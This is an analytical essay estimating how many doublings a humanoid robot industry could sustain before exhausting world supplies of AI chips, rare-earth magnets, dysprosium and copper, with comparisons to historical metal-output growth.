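Almost all AI chips now do work unrelated to robots, such as training and running chatbots and coding agents, recommending videos and choosing advertisements. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding faster than the industry as a whole, and the price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

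With only a tenth of the AI chips, the robot sector could build 6.5 million robots a year in the central case, 8.7 doublings above the 2025 level. Based on the 2025 shares, leading-edge logic factories could make about eight times as many AI chips if they stopped making everything else, which would raise the full ceiling by three doublings. Memory and packaging companies would first have to expand just as much.

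How many chips the robot sector could buy depends on what other buyers can pay. In the central case, a robot uses $1.26 of computing an hour to do $30 of work, so its owner could pay several times the current price of computing. That would be enough to outbid many companies that use AI to recommend videos, but it might not be enough to outbid a company whose AI does the work of engineers or lawyers, because that work is worth more per hour and does not require a robot body.

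Robot owners could also bid for chips that are already in use. A company can switch an AI chip from one job to another within hours, whereas it cannot easily take copper out of a building. AI chip sales since 2022 will total about 53 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough to control about 105 million robots at 1 PFLOP/s each. A sudden rise in demand from robots could therefore draw on several years of past production if other users gave up their chips.

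### Whether chip production would be the main brake

World output of AI computing doubles about every nine months, while robot production in the central case would double every year. If both rates continued, robots would never need the whole supply.

Chip output is unlikely to keep growing so fast. Epoch AI notes that growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and cannot rise by 70% every year for long unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. Part of the growth in computing comes from better chip designs, so the factories have expanded more slowly. Epoch AI's figures imply that output of leading-edge wafers rose by about 53% in 2025, and its estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity imply growth of about 87% that year and 43% in 2026.

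Slower growth in chip output would still considerably delay the date when the robot sector needed the whole supply. If chip output grew by 50% a year and robot production doubled every year, demand would equal supply after 29 doublings instead of 12. If robot production doubled every six months, it would take 17 doublings.

Readers of Binder's first post on the growth of an automated economy debated whether chips would be the main constraint. One commenter thought advanced chip production was plausibly the hardest part of the world's physical capital to double, and that doubling it every year with current technology might be difficult. The commenter still expected a fast industrial explosion overall, but wanted someone to study the problem. A follow-up comment argued that the outcome depended on whether much higher spending could make up for the long lead times of such a complex industry.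 It suggested that chips could hold back the economy's fourth doubling even if they did not hold back the first.

Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that the post was about an economy that already had the right mix of industries, not about how fast today's economy could change. He argued that chips would be too small a share of such an economy's physical capital to limit growth, even if they cost much more than he assumed, and that companies could make up for long lead times by starting more chip plants earlier. He was also sceptical that chips would limit the transition to one, but said he had not investigated this in detail and that his model might obscure the problem by grouping chip-making into a larger industry.

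Binder considers the share small because he estimates that replacing a dollar of yearly wages takes about five cents' worth of data centres. American employers paid roughly $10 trillion in wages and benefits in 2017, the year of his industry data, so replacing all of that labour would take about $500 billion of data centres, or 1.5% of the $34 trillion of capital in his model. If AI needed ten times as much computing, the share would be 15%, and at 100 times the data centres would be worth more than all the other capital. Binder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth greatly, though he expects them to fall quickly. His argument therefore depends on AI needing not much more computing than a brain.

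Building more plants can make up for long lead times, but only with enormous early investment. If a chip plant took three years to build and output doubled every year, the plants under construction would need seven times the capacity of those already running. ASML and other equipment makers would have to expand just as early. Memory customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and lithography machines at SK Hynix, but Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. That supports the commenters' view of the next few years, but doesn't show that the industry would fail to catch up later.

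Chip makers may find expertise harder to get than machines. In their discussion, Cotra and Lee agree that more chip plants would be very profitable, but Lee suspects that the main obstacle is knowledge that Taiwanese engineers have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the industry disappeared, other people might need decades to restart the plants, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on these skills because the work is so valuable, and more capable AI to learn the rest by trial and error. If she is right, the AI that makes robots useful would also make chip plants easier to build. Otherwise, training people to run new plants could take years, even if the industry had enough money and equipment.

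## Rare-earth magnets

Magnets would run short about seven doublings after gear reducers and at about the same point as AI chips in the central case. Current magnet production could supply 55 million to 90 million humanoids a year, about 12 doublings above the 2025 level. Dysprosium, a minor ingredient that helps magnets withstand heat, could run short up to one doubling earlier. Almost nobody refines it outside China, so a robot sector that could not buy from China would run out of it after five or six doublings.

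### From ore to magnet

Humanoid makers use neodymium-iron-boron magnets, the strongest on the market, to keep their motors small and light. These magnets also hold their magnetism well when the motor's coils produce an opposing magnetic field.

Rare earths make up about 30% of the magnet's weight, and most of the rest is iron. The main rare earths are neodymium and praseodymium, which are so similar that refiners usually sell them as a mixture called NdPr.

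Rare earths occur in the same minerals. Mining companies crush the ore, concentrate it and dissolve the rare earths out of it. Refiners then separate the elements, which is difficult because they react almost identically. Other plants turn the separated oxides into metal and melt it with iron and boron. Magnet makers grind the alloy to powder, press it in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, and heat it until it fuses.

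Robot makers buy finished magnets, so supply is best measured at that stage. MarketPublishers' *Global Nd-Fe-B Magnet Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* puts world magnet sales at 315,000 tonnes in 2025. GlobalData's *Global Rare Earths Mining (2026 Review)* puts mine output at 390,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxide, but most of that is cerium and lanthanum, which these magnets hardly use.

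NdPr use provides a check on estimates of magnet output. S&P Global's *NdPr Market Report* (2026) estimates that the world used 108,000 tonnes of NdPr oxide in 2025, 97% of it in magnets. That much oxide contains about 90,000 tonnes of metal, enough for roughly 318,000 tonnes of magnets if none were wasted. But magnet makers lose a lot of material in cutting and grinding, and recycling, mostly of this scrap, provides about 34% of NdPr supply. If the 108,000 tonnes counts recycled metal more than once, output of finished magnets could be as low as 210,000 tonnes. A range of 200,000 to 315,000 tonnes is therefore reasonable.

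### How much magnet a humanoid needs

Published estimates of the magnets in a humanoid robot range from 2 to 4.5 kg, according to *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem* by Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* gives a range of 2–4 kg and reports a forecast that the world will make 890,000 humanoids in 2030, using about 3,200 tonnes of magnets, or 3.6 kg each. The research firm Adamas Intelligence estimates just over 3 kg for a robot with 30 to 40 joints in *First US humanoid pure-play IPO readiesd, Germany’s NEURA raises $1.4B*.

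| Magnets per humanoid | Ceiling if output is 200,000 tonnes | Doublings | Ceiling if output is 315,000 tonnes | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 100 million | 12.6 | 158 million | 13.3 |
| 3 kg | 67 million | 12.0 | 105 million | 12.7 |
| 3.6 kg | 56 million | 11.8 | 88 million | 12.4 |
| 4.5 kg | 44 million | 11.4 | 70 million | 12.1 |

Alden attributes much of the difference between estimates to gearing. Western humanoids tend to use small motors with high-ratio strain wave reducers, so they need only about 2 kg of magnets. Chinese humanoids often use larger motors with very little gearing, which saves money on precision reducers but requires up to 4.5 kg of magnets.

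Robot makers could therefore ease the gear shortage by switching from the first design to the second. The switch lowers the magnet ceiling by only 1.2 doublings, and magnets would otherwise last about seven doublings longer than gears. Large motors with little gearing are too bulky for some joints, but a fast-growing sector would have good reason to use them where they fit.

Magnet use also depends on the number of joints. Boston Dynamics' new Atlas has 56, and Adamas Intelligence's *What Boston Dynamics’ Atlas reveals about the future of NdFeB magnet demand* predicts that the average humanoid will eventually have close to 78. If magnet use per robot rose in proportion, from 3 kg to 6.7 kg, the ceiling would fall by 1.2 doublings. The real increase would probably be smaller, because most of the extra joints would be in the hands, where motors are tiny. Interchangeable hands for different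 jobs could add more motors per robot.

All these figures count only the magnets in the robots themselves. Factory machines also contain magnets, as do many of the wind turbines that might power them. If these needed as much magnet material for each robot built as the robot itself contains, the sector would reach the supply limit one doubling earlier.

Other kinds of robot use far more magnets than humanoids. The 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 needed 3.6 kg of magnets each, or 58 tonnes in total, about 0.02% of world output. S&P Global estimates that robotics as a whole took about 4% of NdPr that year. If production of every kind of robot doubled at the same rate, robots would need the entire supply after 4.6 doublings. But industrial arms have been doubling only about every eight years, so the older parts of the industry would have to grow much faster.

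### Ten billion robots

Adamas Intelligence's *The mountains of metals needed for 10 billion humanoid robots* calculates that making the 10 billion humanoids Elon Musk predicts by 2040 would use 186 times the world's current annual output of neodymium magnets. Adamas did the calculation to show why it considers the prediction unrealistic.

If 10 billion robots need 186 years of current magnet output, as Adamas estimates, one year of output is enough for 54 million robots, 11.7 doublings above the 2025 level. This ceiling does not depend on what Adamas took as current output, but the implied magnet use per robot does. If output was 200,000 tonnes a year, 186 years' worth would be 37 million tonnes, or 3.7 kg per robot. If it was 315,000 tonnes, each robot would need 5.9 kg. The lower figure is much closer to Adamas's other estimate of just over 3 kg.

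The figure of 186 is a total over many years, so magnet makers would not have to expand 186-fold. If robot makers built the 10 billion robots at a constant rate over ten years, they would need 18.6 times current magnet output each year. Adamas instead assumes production of 5 million robots in 2030, growing 99% a year. Production then almost doubles every year, so about half of all the robots, nearly 5 billion, are made in 2040. Magnet makers would have to produce 93 times their current output that year.

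On that path, the sector would pass the 54 million ceiling in 2033 or 2034, with more than six doublings still to go. More recently, Adamas's managing director told S&P Global (2026) that 10 billion robots would require "more than 100 times" current magnet production. Even at exactly 100 times, the ceiling would be 100 million robots, only 0.9 doublings higher.

### Dysprosium and the balance problem

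A neodymium magnet becomes easier to demagnetise as it heats up. Replacing some of the neodymium with dysprosium makes the magnet harder to demagnetise but slightly weaker. Terbium has the same effect, and 1 kg of it can replace 2.5 kg of dysprosium.

Robot makers do not publish the heat ratings of their magnets, but Alden infers from the temperature limits of a typical joint motor that they need magnets rated for 120°C to 150°C. According to a US Department of Energy table, such magnets contain 28 to 42 grams of dysprosium per kilogram. Manufacturers can often halve this by letting dysprosium soak in along the boundaries between the magnet's grains, where demagnetisation tends to start, instead of mixing it throughout. On these assumptions, including the halving, a robot with 3.6 kg of magnets contains about 1.02 kg of NdPr and 63 grams of dysprosium.

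| Metal | World supply in 2024 | Needed per robot | Ceiling, robots per year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NdPr | 87,000 tonnes | 1.02 kg | 85 million | 12.4 |
| Dysprosium and terbium, counted as dysprosium | 4,700 tonnes | 63 g | 75 million | 12.2 |
| Dysprosium alone | 2,700 tonnes | 63 g | 43 million | 11.4 |

Dysprosium sets a lower ceiling than neodymium, but by at most one doubling, and terbium could make up most of the difference. The gap would be larger if robots ran hotter and needed the magnet grades used in electric cars. Each robot would then need about 175 grams of the heat-resisting metals dysprosium and terbium, and the ceiling for the two together would fall to 27 million robots a year, or 10.7 doublings. Robots that work around the clock under heavy loads might need such magnets, unless their makers improved the cooling.

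Dysprosium supply is also harder to expand. A mine produces rare earths in the proportions found in its ore, regardless of demand, which is known as the balance problem. Combining Alden's figures with the total in Argus Media's *China’s recycled rare earth output falls in 2024* suggests that for every tonne of dysprosium in 2024, the world produced about 32 tonnes of NdPr and well over 100 tonnes of other rare earths. A company that opened a mine for its dysprosium would have to find buyers for the other rare earths or treat them as waste.

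Most rare-earth ores contain very little dysprosium. According to Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (US Geological Survey, 2026), it is more common in certain clays. China and Myanmar have long mined these clays, and the Serra Verde mine in Brazil has done so since 2024. If new mines elsewhere quadrupled the supply of NdPr but added no dysprosium, the NdPr ceiling would rise by two doublings while the dysprosium ceiling stayed the same. Adding dysprosium without NdPr is less of a problem, since the clays also contain plenty of neodymium.

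High magnet prices could cover the cost of producing a lot of unwanted cerium. At MarketPublishers' average price of $44 per kilogram, the magnets in a robot cost about $160. If the price rose tenfold, Binder's $30,000 robot would cost about $1,400 more. Robot makers could afford this increase far more easily than makers of refrigerators and loudspeakers. The balance problem therefore makes dysprosium more expensive and slower to obtain, but it does not set a fixed limit on supply.

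### Supply outside China

These ceilings assume that robot makers can buy from the whole world. China produced 94% of the strongest type of neodymium magnet in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). If the same share applies to all neodymium magnets, other countries produced about 19,000 tonnes. That would be enough for 5 million humanoids a year, which production would reach after 8.4 doublings.

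Dysprosium is a much tighter limit. China has refined over 99% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in recent years, according to Adamas Intelligence's *Rare Earth Magnet Market Outlook to 2040* (2026). The 1% refined elsewhere could supply at most 750,000 humanoids a year, or 5.5 doublings, which is close to the ceiling for gears. After China restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, some carmakers in the United States and Europe had to stop production for lack of magnets.

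S&P Global reports that a refinery in France, due to start up in late 2026, will produce 500 tonnes of dysprosium oxide and 100 tonnes of terbium oxide a year. At full output, it would supply enough for about 10 million humanoids a year and raise the ceiling outside China by nearly four doublings. The refinery would still need ore or scrap that contains these metals.

### How fast supply could grow

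The IEA considers magnet making the main bottleneck for countries trying to reduce their dependence on China, because they have few suppliers of the specialised equipment and little experience with the process. For the world as a whole, mining would probably limit growth more than magnet making. In 2025 one Chinese company started building a plant to make 50,000 tonnes of magnet alloy a year, about a sixth of world magnet output. Mines of all kinds that opened between 2020 and 2024 took an average of 17.9 years to develop.

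S&P Global counts more than 30 mining projects under way that could together raise mined NdPr outside China from 12,000 tonnes in 2025 to 81,000 tonnes in 2030. If all of them succeeded, world supply would grow by about two-thirds, or 0.7 doublings. S&P Global expects demand to grow by only about 6% a year. If supply also grew 6% a year while robot production doubled every year, robots would need the whole supply little more than one doubling later than if supply stayed constant.

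Rare-earth reserves are not a near-term limit. The six largest national reserves listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* total more than 80 million tonnes, or about 200 years of current mine output.

### Motors with fewer rare earths

Halving the mass of magnets in each robot would let annual robot production double one more time before it needed the whole world supply of magnets. Cutting the mass by 90% would allow 3.3 more doublings, to about 875 million robots a year if magnet output is 315,000 tonnes a year.

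Ferrite magnets, made mainly from iron oxide, could provide most of a large cut in the robots' use of rare earths. Alden estimates that a ferrite motor has to be about 30% heavier than a neodymium one to produce the same torque. If motors make up a quarter of a 60 kg robot, that adds 4.5 kg, plus whatever the robot needs to carry the extra weight. Ferrite motors are also bulkier, which matters most in the fingers, but hands contain only a modest share of a robot's magnets. If that share were a fifth, a robot with neodymium magnets only in its hands would need 80% less neodymium, and the sector could double 2.3 more times before it needed the whole world supply. A warehouse robot could probably carry the extra weight, though its battery would drain sooner.

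Induction motors have no permanent magnets. Their coils create the whole magnetic field, so they need more copper, and they draw extra current even when the robot is holding a box still. That heats the joint and drains the battery. A car motor rarely has to hold a load without turning, so magnet-free motors suit cars better than robots. Renault has sold cars with a magnet-free motor since 2012, although such cars typically need a larger battery to perform as well as cars with magnet motors.

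Robots could therefore be built with magnets that would otherwise go into cars. Alden estimates that electric cars used about 30,000 tonnes of magnets in their drive motors in 2025, while Argus Media puts the car industry's demand at more than 60,000 tonnes. Those amounts would be enough for between 8 million and 17 million humanoids a year.

Iron nitride is the most speculative of the alternatives. It contains no rare earths and could in theory make very strong magnets, but it demagnetises more easily than neodymium magnets do, which is a serious weakness in a heavily loaded motor. Companies are developing motors that use it. If they solved this problem, robots could be built without rare earths and would not be much heavier. According to Patsnap, a patent-analysis firm, no major humanoid maker has yet filed a patent on alternatives to neodymium magnets for its joints. The magnets cost $160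 a robot, so makers have had little reason to look for alternatives.

Japan provides the best evidence of how much a whole economy can reduce its use of rare earths. After China restricted exports in 2010, the Japanese government worked with manufacturers to use less, and the IEA reports that Japan's total demand fell by 30%. If each robot needed 30% less, the robot sector could grow by only another half a doubling before it needed the whole world supply.

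## Copper: annual output and reserves

Copper would probably run short after chips and magnets. The robots themselves contain so little of it that the world's mines could supply enough for 2.9 billion to 5.8 billion humanoids a year, more than 17 doublings above the 2025 level. But the sector would need much more copper for the solar panels, batteries, power lines and data centres that keep the robots running. Including this copper lowers the ceiling to around 310 million robots a year, a little over 14 doublings above the 2025 level.

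### Copper inside the robot

A humanoid contains 4 to 8 kg of copper, according to S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026). The motors hold 2 to 3.5 kg of it and the wiring 1 to 2 kg. The rest is in the battery, sensors and chips.

The world's mines produced about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026). Dividing this by 4 to 8 kg of copper per robot gives the ceiling for the robots alone. Refineries produced about 29 million tonnes because they also process scrap. Counting all of it would raise the ceilings by 0.3 doublings, but mine output is easier to compare with the copper still in the ground.

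S&P Global's 2026 copper study assumes that factories will build 2.1 billion robots in 2040 with 8 kg of copper each, which would require 16.5 million tonnes that year. The press release for the study, *Substantial Shortfall in Copper Supply Widens* (2026), also gives the figure for robots as an annual one. An S&P Global news article, however, reports 16.5 million tonnes as the copper required to have 10 billion humanoids in operation by 2040, which seems to imply 1.65 kg each. Using that figure would make the ceiling 2.3 doublings too high. At 8 kg each, 10 billion robots would contain about 80 million tonnes, or three and a half years of mine output. Adamas Intelligence's estimate for the same number of humanoids is similar, at four times current world production, or about 9 kg each.

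### Copper in the power supply and data centres

Binder assumes that a working robot draws about 1 kW and that a server running 30 robots draws about 12 kW, or 0.4 kW per robot. Each robot therefore needs 1.4 kW of electricity around the clock.

If the electricity comes from solar panels, each robot needs 7 kW of capacity, because night and cloud reduce the panels' average output to perhaps 20% of their maximum. S&P Global estimates that solar farms use 2.2 tonnes of copper per megawatt, including the copper in cables, inverters and transformers. That comes to about 15 kg per robot.

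A robot that works at night also needs stored electricity. The battery pack of an average electric car contains about 41 kg of copper. If the pack holds 60 kilowatt-hours, that is 0.7 kg per kilowatt-hour, and storing 16 hours of electricity for one robot takes about 15 kg of copper.

Data centres use even more copper per unit of power. Those that train AI models average 39 tonnes per megawatt, according to S&P Global, mostly in wiring, power equipment and cooling. At 0.4 kW of data-centre power per robot, that is about 16 kg of copper per robot.

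The grid figure is the roughest. S&P Global expects power lines and transformers for data centres to take about 0.5 million tonnes of copper in 2040, when companies add 36 gigawatts of data centres. That implies about 14 kg for each kilowatt of new demand, or 20 kg per robot. But S&P Global assigned grid copper to data centres by their share of electricity use, so this figure includes some copper that replaces old lines.

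| Part of total intensity | Copper per robot |
|---|---|
| Inside the robot | 8 kg |
| Solar panels and their equipment | 15 kg |
| Batteries for the night | 15 kg |
| Data centres | 16 kg |
| Power grid | 20 kg |
| Total | 74 kg |

The figures for solar farms, data centres and the grid may overlap, so the table may count some transformers twice. It leaves out the copper in robot factories, for which there is no good estimate. Manufacturing waste matters less for copper than for most inputs, since manufacturers recycle nearly all of their copper scrap.

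The copper already in use gives a rough check. Buildings, power systems, vehicles and machines contain more than 450 million tonnes, about 130 kg for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. That includes homes and family cars, which robots don't need, but also the factories missing from the table.

| What the estimate includes | Copper per robot | Ceiling, robots per year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
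| Robot only, low estimate | 4 kg | 5.8 billion | 18.5 |
| Robot only, high estimate | 8 kg | 2.9 billion | 17.5 |
| Robot, power supply and data centres | 74 kg | 310 million | 14.2 |
| As much as the world now has per worker | 130 kg | 180 million | 13.4 |

The result depends only moderately on the copper used in solar panels, and more on computing. An older figure of 5.5 tonnes per megawatt for the panels would raise the total to 97 kg and lower the ceiling by 0.4 doublings. If a robot needed ten times as much computing as Binder assumes, data centres and their electricity would raise the total to about 340 kg, and the sector would need all of the world's copper after 12 doublings, though it would have run out of AI chips long before then.

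Solar panels and batteries might limit the power supply before copper does. At the 310 million ceiling, the sector would need about 2,200 gigawatts of new solar panels a year, four times what the world installed in 2025. It would also need more than three times the world's current battery output. At present rates of production, both would run short about two doublings before copper. But those industries have grown much faster than mining, with yearly solar installations rising more than fourfold between 2020 and 2025. The sector could also use gas or nuclear power, and a small sector could draw power from the existing grid.

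### How quickly mines could respond

Annual copper mine output has grown by about 7 million tonnes since 2010, according to S&P Global. That is about 2.4% a year, a rate at which output doubles in 29 years. If mining kept growing at this rate while robot production doubled every year, the robot sector would need the whole copper supply only about half a year later than if mine output stayed flat.

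Even that growth may not last. In its baseline forecast, S&P Global expects mine output to peak at 27 million tonnes in 2030 and fall to 22 million in 2040, as output from old mines declines faster than planned projects replace it. It expects demand, excluding humanoid robots, to rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040. More recycling would cover part of the difference, but supply would still fall about 10 million tonnes short.

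Refined copper is in surplus, and the International Copper Study Group expects the surplus to more than triple in 2027 (Jamasmie, *Copper surplus to widen as refined output rebounds*, 2026). But in July the IEA warned that the longer-term outlook had "worsened considerably" after a conflict in the Middle East and a Chinese export ban disrupted supplies of sulphuric acid, which some producers use to dissolve copper out of ore (Els, *Acid test*, 2026).

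The larger problem for a robot sector is how long new mines take to open. S&P Global estimates that turning known but undeveloped reserves into a working mine typically takes 15 to 20 years of exploration and development. At 74 kg per robot, the sector would use 1% of the world's annual copper supply when it made about 3 million robots a year, and 6.6 more doublings would bring it to 100%. If robot production doubled every year, that would take 6.6 years, so a mine started when the sector reached 1% would open about ten years too late.

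Expanding an existing mine is usually quicker than opening a new one, and expansions make up 48% of the new supply in S&P Global's list of planned projects. Robots could also speed up construction. But permits and financing take time too, and more workers would not necessarily shorten either.

The robot sector could afford to outbid other buyers for copper. At the average London price for 2025, which Flanagan puts at $4.40 a pound, the 74 kg of copper needed for a robot and everything that supports it costs about $720. A tenfold price rise would add about $6,500, which Binder's robot would earn back in about nine days of continuous work. With a tenth of mine output, the sector could build 31 million robots a year, 10.9 doublings above the 2025 level. Beyond that, it would increasingly have to take copper from builders, carmakers and power companies.

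Higher prices would also bring in more scrap. Products containing about 8.4 million tonnes of copper reached the end of their lives in 2025, and recyclers recovered only about half of that copper. Recovering the rest would add about 4 million tonnes a year, less than a quarter of the increase needed to double annual output. The 450 million tonnes of copper in use equals almost 20 years of mine output, but most of it is in walls, cables and machines that people still need.

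### How long the copper in the ground would last

Reserves are the copper that companies could mine profitably today. Flanagan puts them at 980 million tonnes, about 43 years of output at the 2025 rate. Resources also include deposits too poor or too remote to mine at present, and estimates of undiscovered deposits. The latest global assessment, from 2015, found 1.5 billion tonnes in identified deposits and estimated another 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones, for a total of 5 billion tonnes.

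Suppose mines could expand fast enough for the robot sector's demand to keep doubling every year past the absorption date. Doubling every year is a continuous growth rate of 0.693 a year, so the sector's cumulative copper use equals its current yearly demand divided by 0.693. On the absorption date that is 23 / 0.693, or 33 million tonnes, and it doubles every year after that.

| Doublings after the absorption date | Yearly demand, million tonnes | Total used so far, million tonnes |
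|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 33 |
| 1 | 46 | 66 |
| 2 | 92 | 133 |
| 3 | 184 | 265 |
| 4 | 368 | 531 |
| 5 | 736 | 1,062 |
| 6 | 1,472 | 2,124 |
| 7 | 2,944 | 4,247 |
| 8 | 5,888 | 8,495 |

The total passes the 980 million tonnes of reserves after 4.9 doublings and the 5 billion tonnes of resources after 7.2. Bartlett's formula for a finite stock gives the same answers. So although reserves are more than 40 times annual output, they would give the sector less than five extra years of growth, and by the end of that period mines would have to produce about 30 times as much copper as they do now.

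Other buyers would shorten this time slightly. If they kept using 23 million tonnes a year from the start, they would take more than 400 million tonnes of the reserves, and the reserves would run out about ten months sooner. The resources would last almost as long as they would without other buyers.

Copper keeps its properties when recycled, so the copper in a worn-out robot's motors can be reused in a new robot. The copper in the ground therefore limits how many robots and how much equipment can exist at once, while annual output limits how fast the sector can add to them. At 74 kg per robot, today's reserves are enough for about 13 billion robots. Recycled copper could supply replacements for many of them.

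### Poorer ore

Mining companies tend to dig up the richest ore first. The average ore at South American mines contained 1.3% copper in 2000 and 0.7% in 2024, according to S&P Global. At 0.7%, a mine has to crush almost twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, which takes more machinery, water and electricity.

Binder estimates how far this could go if the whole economy grew. He assumes that doubling the economy requires roughly doubling the total amount of copper ever mined, now about 800 million tonnes. He uses records of the amount of copper in deposits of each grade to estimate how far the ore grade would fall. The capital that mines need per tonne of copper is inversely proportional to the grade, because halving the grade doubles the rock they must process. The last column below gives his estimates converted to the robot sector's growth.

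| Size of the economy | Grade of the poorest ore mined | Mining capital per tonne of copper | Doublings after the absorption date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | about 0.5% | 1 | – |
| 2 times | 0.37% | about 1.35 times | 4.6 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times | 6.6 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | about 3.3 times | 7 to 8 |

Binder finds that these increases, which are modest for such a large expansion, would slow overall growth only slightly. He may even have overestimated them. He reasons that nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, but S&P Global's figure of 450 million tonnes suggests that little more than half is. If so, doubling the stock in use would take much less new copper than he assumes.

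The estimates become unreliable near a grade of 0.1%. Above that grade, copper forms separate mineral grains. A mine can grind the rock and float the grains off in a bath of chemicals and bubbles, although this is practical only down to about 0.2%. Below about 0.1%, most of the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock. Binder estimates that breaking down the rock to extract them would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. The geologist Brian Skinner proposed this "mineralogical barrier" in 1976. If he was right, there is also little ore with grades in between, so miners could not move gradually from one kind of rock to the other.

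### Aluminium instead of copper

Many buyers would switch to aluminium long before copper mining reached that barrier. Aluminium conducts about 61% as well as copper for the same thickness of wire, but it has a third of the density. An aluminium cable that carries the same current therefore needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area, making it about 1.3 times as thick, but it weighs half as much. Binder estimates that motors and transformers with aluminium coils are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones.

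The extra size of aluminium conductors matters least outdoors. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium, so the copper in the grid is mainly in underground cables and transformers. If aluminium replaced half of the copper in the sector's solar farms and grid, each robot would need about 57 kg of copper instead of 74 kg, which would add only 0.4 doublings. Replacing all of it would add 0.9.

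Data centres have limited room for the thicker cables that aluminium requires. S&P Global describes copper as "non-negotiable" in dense AI facilities, because bulky aluminium cables can block airflow and copper carries heat away better. Optical fibre can replace some of the cables between servers, but that would save only 4 to 5 tonnes of copper per megawatt, about an eighth of the total. Space is also tight inside a robot's joints, and an aluminium-wound motor 1.3 times as large may not fit in a robot's hand.

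The robot sector could benefit more from other buyers replacing copper than from replacing it in its own equipment. Cars used about 4 million tonnes of copper in 2025, and power grids used 4.3 million. For many years, the copper industry expected customers to start switching to aluminium when copper cost 3.5 to 4 times as much, but S&P Global finds that a single ratio has become a less reliable guide. Many companies have already made the easiest substitutions.

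Aluminium ore is so plentiful that aluminium supply depends mainly on electricity for smelting, which takes about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne. Replacing 17 kg of copper in a robot's power supply would take about 9 kg of aluminium. Smelting that much uses about 130 kilowatt-hours, as much as the robot and its server use in four days.

### Enough copper for a hundred times more energy

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that shortages of materials are unlikely to set a low ceiling on industrial growth. It considers producing 100 times as much energy as today by covering 2% of the oceans with solar panels. That would take 3.6 billion megawatts of panels. But at 5.5 tonnes of copper per megawatt, the panels would need 20 billion tonnes, several times the world's estimated copper resources.

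The paper argues that the Earth's crust contains far more copper than the resource estimates include. It calculates that the continental crust holds 132 trillion tonnes and concludes that better mining technology would have to make only 15% of it available. This calculation contains several errors, and correcting them mostly strengthens the argument. The 20 billion tonnes needed for the panels is 0.015% of 132 trillion, not 15%. The mass given for the crust, 2.171 × 10²² kg, is about 22 quintillion tonnes, not 2.2 quintillion, so the crust holds ten times as much copper as the paper states, and the panels would need less than 0.002% of it. However, the paper's total for known and estimated resources, 6.58 billion tonnes, counts reserves twice and includes copper that people have already mined. The correct total is 5 billion tonnes, which is less than the 8 billion or so that the panels would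 need even with S&P Global's lower figure for the copper in solar farms.

Nearly all of this copper would be hard to extract because its concentration is below the mineralogical barrier of 0.1%. The crust averages only 0.006% copper. Extracting it would take an enormous amount of energy, though a civilisation with 100 times today's energy supply might be able to spare it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect better technology to use less copper or find substitutes, which seems more likely than refining ordinary rock on that scale.

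They add that it is hard to find a valuable mineral whose available reserves people have ever used up, because mining methods have tended to improve as demand grew. That is good evidence that the world will not run out of copper. But demand was growing by a few percent a year, so companies had decades to find deposits and develop new methods, rather than the few years they would have if a robot sector doubled every year.

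The absorption date depends on how much copper mines and refineries can deliver in a year, not on how much copper is in the crust. At the 2025 rate of mining, the 8 billion tonnes for the solar panels would take about 350 years to produce. To produce it in 20 years, the world would first have to expand mining capacity to 17 times its present level for the panels alone.

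## How supply grew and intensity fell in other fast-growing industries

Copper output grows by only a few percent a year, which would hardly delay the date when a robot sector doubling every year needed all of it. But producers might expand faster if one industry's orders were soaring, and that industry might also learn to use less of the material. Solar companies, for example, kept growing mainly by cutting the silver in each panel, while battery makers kept growing mainly because lithium producers multiplied their output.

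### Thirty-two metals over four decades

The record growth rate of 14.7% a year for metal output comes from a survey by Kavlak and colleagues. They took the 32 metals with unbroken yearly production figures from 1972 to 2012 and fitted a steady growth rate to every 18-year period. They chose 18 years to match their projections, which run from 2012 to 2030.

The median growth rate was 2.3% a year, which doubles output in about 30 years. Growth exceeded 9% a year in only one period in twenty. At 9%, output grows almost fivefold in 18 years, and at the record rate it grows about twelvefold. A robot sector that doubled every year would grow 262,000-fold in that time.

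Kavlak and colleagues then compared these rates with the growth that three kinds of solar panel would require. In their main scenario, the world installs 275 gigawatts of panels in 2030 and gets 8% of its electricity from solar power. Each row below assumes that all panels installed that year are the kind that uses that row's metal.

| Metal | Output in 2012 | Output needed in 2030 | Growth needed per year |
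|---|---|---|---|
| Indium | 780 tonnes | 8,250 tonnes | 14% |
| Tellurium | 500 tonnes | 20,760 tonnes | 23% |
| Silicon | 7.8 million tonnes | 12.2 million tonnes | 2.5% |

Silicon output needs to grow least because solar panels used a tiny fraction of it in 2012. Even if silicon panels supplied all the world's electricity, silicon output would not have to grow faster than metal output has grown before. Tellurium is at the other extreme, since panels already took 40% of a very small supply. If its output grew at the record 14.7%, manufacturers could make only 80 gigawatts of tellurium panels in 2030. Indium would allow 340 gigawatts.

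Like dysprosium, indium and tellurium are by-products. Indium comes from zinc ore, and tellurium from copper refining. If zinc producers had recovered all the indium in the ore they mined in 2012, they would have had 16% of the amount needed for 2030. The equivalent figure for tellurium is 7%.

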